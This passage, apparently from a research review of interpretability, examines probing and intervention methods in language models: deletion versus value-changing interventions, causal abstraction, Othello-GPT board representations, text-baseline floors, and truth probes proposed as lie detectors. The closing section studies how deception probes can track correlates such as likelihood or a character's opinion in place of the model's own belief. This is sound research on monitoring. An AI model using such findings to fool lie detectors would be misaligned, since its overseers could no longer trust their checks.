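In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defend interventions based on probes. They object that earlier critics tested whether a model could be retrained to use the information left after removal, rather than whether the existing model uses it. This objection has little force against Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the classifier frozen during removal. The stronger objection is that the critics had tested only methods that delete a property, not ones that change its value.

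AlterRep, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), uses the same probes as INLP. It pushes the activations across the boundary where singular and plural look the same, whereas INLP stops at that boundary.

Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target was the number of the subject ("boy"). The property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They scored each intervention with separate probes, trained on data in which the two numbers were independent:

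- *Completeness* measures whether the target changed as intended. If the aim is to make the subject plural, it is the probability that the separate probe gives to "plural". If the aim is to delete the number, it is 1 when the probe is split evenly and 0 when it is certain.
- *Selectivity* measures whether the other property stayed the same. It is 1 if the probe's prediction for "keys" doesn't change and 0 if it changes as much as possible. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

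The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either part is low. In BERT's last layer, four of the six methods scored as follows at their best settings:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
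| RLACE | Deletes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Nonlinear methods that change a property's value did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three layers. The more complete an intervention was, the more it tended to reduce BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb.

INLP and RLACE may score low on completeness partly because of how completeness is measured. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the scoring probes were never trained on activations like the ones deletion produces. Canby and colleagues think this explanation is likely and consider the problem a flaw in the idea of deletion itself.

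Their results support changing a property rather than deleting it, but AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 means that it may still have side effects, and the experiment measured only one of the many properties an intervention might disturb. The scores also come from probes, which may not use the activations in the same way as BERT's later layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where its own method achieved perfect completeness.

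### Mappings that fit random networks

Researchers can also test the more detailed hypothesis that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They copy part of the network's activations from its run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the hypothesis is right. If it consistently does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

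The prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. If researchers replace that stored value with the one from a prompt where the first person gives, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The network should also output "Kristi" when researchers copy over the matching part of its activations from that prompt.

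The stored value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a reversible map, usually linear, that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between inputs and convert the result back to activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm fits any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each layer has activations leading to every possible output. The swapped coordinates then determine which inputs they came from, so a sufficiently complex map can convert them into activations that give the required answer.

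In practice, nonlinear maps fitted even networks that couldn't do the task. With these maps, versions of the Pythia language model with random weights matched the name algorithm in 100% of swaps. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Defenders of causal abstraction can therefore reasonably require that a map work on new kinds of input. Ordinary held-out data isn't demanding enough, because the 100% result on random networks came from new prompts that used names from the training data.

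The researchers also suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network encodes the property linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, which was also a problem with powerful probes. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network got the task right. Running the same analysis on a random network would show how much of the fit comes from the map.

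### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the three criteria from the first section into tests of whether a network's activations represent a property:

1. **Information.** A probe for the property succeeds on new examples.
2. **Use.** Reducing the information about the property, while leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse in the expected way.
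3. **Misrepresentation.** When the activations are wrong about the property, correcting them improves the output.

Removing a property is evidence that the model uses it only if the model's behavior changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the subject's number, deleting the number should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would make the predictions worse, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the number, because the model would still prefer the singular verb. Worse performance on inputs where the property is irrelevant would suggest that the intervention had side effects.

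By this standard, BERT's errors support Elazar and colleagues' claim about parts of speech. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal.

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would edit the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, the model should then rate the sentence as more grammatical.

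Harding treats INLP as only a rough test of use because it ignores nonlinear information, may disturb other properties, and removes all the linear information about the target property when a small reduction would do. A better intervention would change several different probes' predictions of the target property, with a penalty for changing probes' predictions of other properties. Nobody can check every property, so the evidence for a representation is always a matter of degree. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

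### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, using experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, so its immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region itself contributes.

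When researchers disable some attention heads (components that move information between words), later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from removing a property may therefore mean that the network has a backup. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways could each produce the behaviour.

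*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) shows why this matters for language models that reason in words. The study used tiny transformers that read a rationale and then produced a claim. The researchers gave each network one rationale but inserted the activations from another. The claim followed the inserted activations in only 31% of 64 cases in an ordinary network, compared with 73% to 89% in networks trained to keep claims consistent with rationales.

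*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines signals in a model's activations that let a probe predict the final answer before the model finishes reasoning. Such a signal might represent the model's decision, or only the candidate answer it is about to mention. In an exploratory test, swapping the signal often changed the next candidate mentioned, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The signal therefore affected what the model wrote next, but there was hardly any evidence that it controlled the final answer.

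The researchers don't rule out that a decision existed elsewhere in the activations, since their probe may have captured only part of what the model uses. They had planned a different intervention as their main test, but it failed a check that it worked properly, so they drew no causal conclusion from it.

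## Othello boards and city coordinates: what a probe adds to the input text

The claim that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the board is among the most tested claims about representations. Researchers can calculate the correct board at every move, and they have tested the claim with both probes and interventions. Their results depended heavily on how they labelled the squares, and some of the probes' accuracy came from information already available in simple features of the input. This second problem also affects probes that read the locations of cities, or the age of a chatbot's user, from a language model.

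### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares where players can move. The researchers gave the network no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.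 Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is right about 47% of the time. These were the probes' best accuracies across the layers:

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
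|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| Nonlinear | 74.6 | 98.3 |

The linear probe gained little from the network's training, while the nonlinear probe gained a lot. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear way. To test whether it uses this representation, they edited it:

1. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
2. Adjust the activations at the latest move by gradient descent, so that the probe reports the altered board.
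3. Repeat the adjustment at each later layer. Otherwise those layers would bring back the original board from activations that the researchers hadn't edited.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on the altered board.

If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not change the activations. They also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence because the network could not have learned how to respond to those boards from its training games.

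### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The conclusion that the representation is nonlinear depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while a linear probe for black and white reached at most 75.0%.

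The difference comes from the players taking turns. Let a disc's owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let the player about to move be 1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour is then

colour = owner × player to move

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't multiply these two quantities, but a nonlinear probe can. The network has no need to convert owners into colours, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

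With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" just by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about as good as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an intervention.

Later work extended the result to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

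*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This fits the start of a game better than the end. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got the whole board right, and this became more common as the board filled up. Every empty square is more likely to be a legal move later in a game, so a simpler rule that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still worked, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board throughout, though probably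 alongside some other method.

### What disc placement already predicts

Li and colleagues used a network with random weights as their baseline. Garg used a harder baseline, which was how much of the board someone could predict without flipping any discs.

That score is a floor in the sense of the first section, and U is again the share of the headroom between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers. In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained ordinary classifiers on three sets of features, each of which included the one before:

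- The square's position and the number of moves so far gave an accuracy of 0.62.
- Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far it was from the latest move raised this to 0.66.
- Adding whether anyone had ever played on the square, who it was, and how long ago raised it to 0.80.

The last set describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Any headroom above it comes from the flips. Garg trained new probes on the original network and compared them with this floor:

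| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe did worse than disc placement alone. The original linear probe did better, at 79.6%, but only matched disc placement. It still beat the network with random weights by six points, so the random network was too easy a comparison in this case.

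The nonlinear probe's U of 0.45 is an underestimate because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square. The original nonlinear probe's 98.3% accuracy would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor if the two sets of test positions were equally hard.

A low U also doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The first and last rows of the table come from the same network and differ mainly in their labels. A probe can even score below the floor when the activations add something new, if they have also lost some of what the simple features contain. To check for this, Garg gave linear probes both the placement features and the activations. Adding the activations didn't improve accuracy for the black and white labels, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "yours".

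### Place names and coordinates

Because language models learn from text about the real world, it is harder to say what a simple description of their input would leave out. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models three sets of place names: about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate.

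Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such a probe could work on a model that has no map. The model might have one feature for being in France and another for being in Japan. A probe could predict each country's average latitude by giving the first feature a weight of 46 and the second 36, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data, or a whole state or borough for the smaller maps. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the region raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 for the world, from 0.121 to 0.188 for the United States, and from 0.262 to 0.433 for New York. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the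 right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own. They acknowledge that the model could instead have a hierarchy of membership features that don't follow national borders.

Garg tested a simpler worry, that the spelling of a name gives away its location. Some names in the data contain the answer, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The floor came from counting sequences of two to four characters in each name, using the same training and test places as the original probes. Gurnee and Tegmark had also probed for dates, so the comparison covers those too:

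| What the probe predicts | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
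| Publication of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts a surprising amount about where places are, but the probes for the world and the United States do much better. For New York, the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, partly because the largest model did relatively well on New York, but that model may just be better at using borough names and street numbers.

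Beating a spelling floor shows that the model adds knowledge, but that knowledge need not be a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) therefore uses a richer control, static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with. If the name of a French town often appears near "Paris" and "French", its vector will reflect roughly where it is. The paper also distinguishes sorting places into the right country from ordering them correctly within a country, both of which a map would require. In the random-network test described earlier, the last layers of Pythia predicted location clearly better than random copies that kept its trained word embeddings, which gives some reason to expect more than word associations.

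### Chatbot users' age, gender and education

Comparison with a text-only baseline most weakened a claim about chatbots. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. They had no suitable conversations with real users, so they asked language models to write some. One prompt specified a male user and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

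They trained two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute) to the conversation and recorded the activations at the end. For control probes, they used the end of the user's last message. They also steered the chatbot by adding each probe's direction to its activations while it answered 30 questions per attribute. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers went with which kind of user, so chance was 50%. Garg later trained a classifier on the words and character sequences in the same conversations:

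| Attribute | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering, reading probe | Steering, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 93% | 97% |

Every reading probe scored within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scored below the floor. Chen and colleagues had argued that, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But this rise shows only that the attributes are easier to read from later layers, and a classifier with no access to the chatbot predicted them just as well.

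The text classifier partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Given the floor, these conversations can't settle whether the chatbot represents its users, because they were written to reveal the users' attributes. The steering results are separate evidence that the directions affect the chatbot's answers. In one example, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The control probes were less accurate than the reading probes but steered better, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to which direction would change the output most. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that the chatbot represents the four attributes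 independently, so changing "socioeconomic status" might also change education.

Chen and colleagues also had 19 people use the chatbot with a dashboard showing the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 people had college degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, female, college-educated" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time.

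A user's true gender may also be the wrong thing to compare the readings with, because the claim is about the gender the chatbot infers, which can be wrong. One man got suggestions to wear dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the reading was wrong about his gender but consistent with the chatbot's responses.

A better dataset would make the wording uninformative or misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request needs. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers trained on the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, where particular words often reveal the label. For sentiment, it reached only 0.83, while a probe reached 0.97.

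### Two ways to lose headroom

U becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. For age, the text floor is only 0.02 below the ceiling, so a one-percentage-point difference in a probe's accuracy changes U by about 0.5. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways, and the experiment with made-up scientific studies illustrates both. The networks in that experiment had to weight studies by

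1 / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is a study's sampling variance, which the network was given, and τ² is how much the true effects differ between studies, which it had to infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight.

There is little headroom if the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity. Suppose τ² can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the sampling variance σ² is 0.1, the study's weight can range from 1.7 to 10, so inferring τ² matters a great deal. If σ² is 10, the weight is between 0.095 and 0.1 whatever τ² is, so σ² alone predicts it almost perfectly and the floor is close to the ceiling.

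Headroom also vanishes if the data contain little information about the hidden quantity. When studies are very noisy, their results vary widely whether or not the true effects differ. Nobody could infer τ² accurately from such results, so the ceiling is close to the floor.

When the data changed in that experiment, the probe's raw score fell but its share of the headroom hardly moved. The floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the lost headroom came from noisier data. Using linear probes throughout, Garg found that the improvement over the floor fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom available to a linear probe fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Comparing the scores with the floor alone would have been misleading, because the representation would have seemed to get much worse.

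Different floors can also exaggerate the gap between two datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a similar quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. The probes reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

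U depends on which simple features the researcher chooses for the floor. Against the weakest Othello floor, which uses only the square's position and the move number, the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom. Against the disc-placement floor, the probe scores below the floor itself. The "mine" and "yours" result is much less sensitive, falling from 0.96 to 0.92, though a floor that roughly approximated the flips would lower it further. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting a series of floors when there is no obvious choice.

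For language models, the floor measures what a simple classifier can learn from the text using only the probe's training examples, not everything the text contains. By the data-processing inequality, the text holds at least as much information as the activations do, so a better classifier might raise the floor.

The ceiling is often unknown. Nobody knows how accurately the best possible system could locate a place from its name, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which makes U too low if the true ceiling is lower. For places in the world, the largest Llama-2 model recovers 77% of the headroom with a ceiling of 1, but would recover 88% if the true ceiling were 0.95. Underestimating the floor makes U too high, so these values are only approximate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule that doesn't need a ceiling. It counts a probe as evidence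 of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer, and then reports the margin in percentage points.

Normalising a probe's score against a floor and a ceiling doesn't show how important a property is to the network either. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model from which probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that speaker identity shapes the representation more than speech sounds do. Floors and ceilings would show how much each probe adds to simple features of the audio, but not how much of the representation each property accounts for.

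A high U also doesn't show that the network uses the information. The interventions provide that evidence for Othello, but the evidence for places and dates is much weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track location or time, and changing one time neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. That is some evidence that the model uses a representation of time, but it doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates of places.

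## Truth and deception probes: from testing a hypothesis to detecting lies

Researchers first used truth probes to test the hypothesis that a language model represents whether a statement is true, separately from the text it outputs. The same kind of probe is now a candidate lie detector, which someone might use to decide whether to trust a particular reply. Truth is harder to isolate than the latitude of a city because it correlates with many other properties of text, such as how common a claim is. A lie detector also needs labels for what the model believes, which nobody can look up.

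### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even when people don't know the right answers. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
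2. Record the model's activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, using only the loss below and no labels.

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

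The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Swapping true and false leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation was more accurate on each test set. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

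The result most relevant to lie detection came from showing models several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe on that model stayed accurate, scoring 82.1% without the wrong examples and 83.8% with them. The wrong examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

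Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. If the probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is exactly zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property from the activations, so the researchers also ran experiments.

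In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt asking whether a film review was positive. They then trained 50 contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes that differed only in their starting weights. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods also picked up the word. A plot of the activations still showed some separation between positive and negative reviews, so the model had not lost the information, but the methods had found a more prominent difference.

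No real dataset would contain that distraction, but a second experiment used a more realistic one. The researchers inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her answer to each question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion. This is a serious problem for a lie detector because a model has to represent what other people think to predict text well, so a probe could satisfy the consistency test by reading a character's beliefs instead of the model's own.

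### True statements and likely ones

Training with labels avoids some of this ambiguity, but the labels may correlate with something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that an earlier set of truth probes trained with labels failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simple statements that a model is likely to judge correctly. These were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

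Their preferred probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to Spanish translations in the larger Llama-2 models. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on ordinary translations, where truth and likelihood were closely correlated (0.95), but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. For negated translations, the correlation was −0.89. Negation can make false statements likely, as in "Paris is not in France", because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in".

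Garg later checked how much of the truth probes' accuracy the wording of the statements could explain. The floor, again from classifiers trained on sequences of words and characters, was close to chance for most of the datasets but 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" ones. This is because a few words nearly determine the answer. If a statement begins "Ninety-two is larger than", for example, it is usually true. High accuracy within those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the model. Transfer to other datasets is much better evidence:

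| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the results in the first two rows. Likelihood can't easily explain the second row, because true negated translations tend to be less likely than false ones. But the last two rows support Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. In the larger model, a probe trained only on ordinary statements about cities did worse than chance on their negations. In the smaller model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements was wrong 93% of the time on "smaller than" statements. Those probes had learned something that correlated with truth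 in the training data but with falsehood in the test data. For cities, this could be how closely a city and a country are associated.

Marks and Tegmark also moved the activations along each probe's direction and measured whether the model changed its judgement of Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

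| Statements used to find the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Larger than, smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The direction for likely text changed the model's answers more than the direction from number comparisons did, even though the number-comparison direction gave a very accurate truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the translations used as test statements. The intervention shows that these directions affect the model's answers, but these test statements can't show whether the model is using truth or likelihood.

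Even the probes that pass every transfer test may not detect truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they accept that the probes could be detecting whether a claim is commonly believed or easy to verify. Distinguishing these possibilities would require statements that are true but widely disbelieved.

### Equally accurate probes that respond to different things

Training on statements together with their negations helps because it breaks a correlation. Let T be 1 if a statement is true, and let N be 1 if the city and country in it belong together. In ordinary statements about cities, T and N are always equal. In the negated ones they are always opposite. Now consider a probe whose score is T + αN, the same kind of mixture as in Klein's restaurant example:

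| Statement | T | N | Score if α = 0.5 | Score if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

When α is 2, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, so a transfer test exposes it. When α is 0.5, every true statement scores higher than every false one, so the probe has an AUROC of 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, just like a probe that measures only T. But a third of its highest score comes from association. Changing N while keeping T fixed reveals this. Going from "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in Japan" keeps the statement true but lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.

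Klein made edits of this kind in four settings, each with a target property and a "nuisance" that the probe should ignore. One was the restaurant reviews from the first section, where people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model changed the first name, pronouns and other gendered words. In product reviews, it added or removed either negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). The same model and one from the Qwen family then checked all the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted.

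The training data made target and nuisance agree 90% of the time. In each setting, Klein compared 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in their layer, method and settings, on each of two language models. The percentages below show how far a nuisance edit moved the score, relative to the distance between the two target classes. They cover only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best:

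| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative review | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |
| Negative review | First person | 11–22% | 6–25% |

For the surgeons and nurses, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.998, but one could be more than four times as sensitive to gender as another. Choosing the more accurate probe didn't reliably reduce sensitivity to nuisance variables such as gender. The rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

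The two product-review settings show that the sensitivity came from correlations in the training data. In natural reviews, negation is more common when the writer is unhappy, while first-person wording has almost nothing to do with sentiment. But when Klein gave both the same correlation with sentiment in the training data, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. A truth probe could therefore pick up a quirk of its training statements that has no natural connection with truth.

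Klein tested several remedies:

- **Breaking the correlation in the training data.** This removed most of the systematic effect. In the restaurant reviews, edits still moved the best Qwen probes' scores by 2% to 28% on average, and individual reviews often moved further in one direction or the other.
- **Choosing probes by their accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagree.** For Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from 69% to 54% for food and from 22% to 13% for gender. The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012 in the main settings.
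- **Removing the nuisance direction before training the probe.** With such probes among the options, the same selection rule lowered sensitivity to 34% for food and 3% for gender, at an average cost of at most 0.007.

These reduce accuracy only slightly, but all of them need labels for the nuisance. The two models that checked the edits often gave different verdicts, and two further models classified 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, for instance because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength. Klein tested only linear probes on two fairly small models, mostly using activations averaged over the whole text.

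### Turning a probe into a detector

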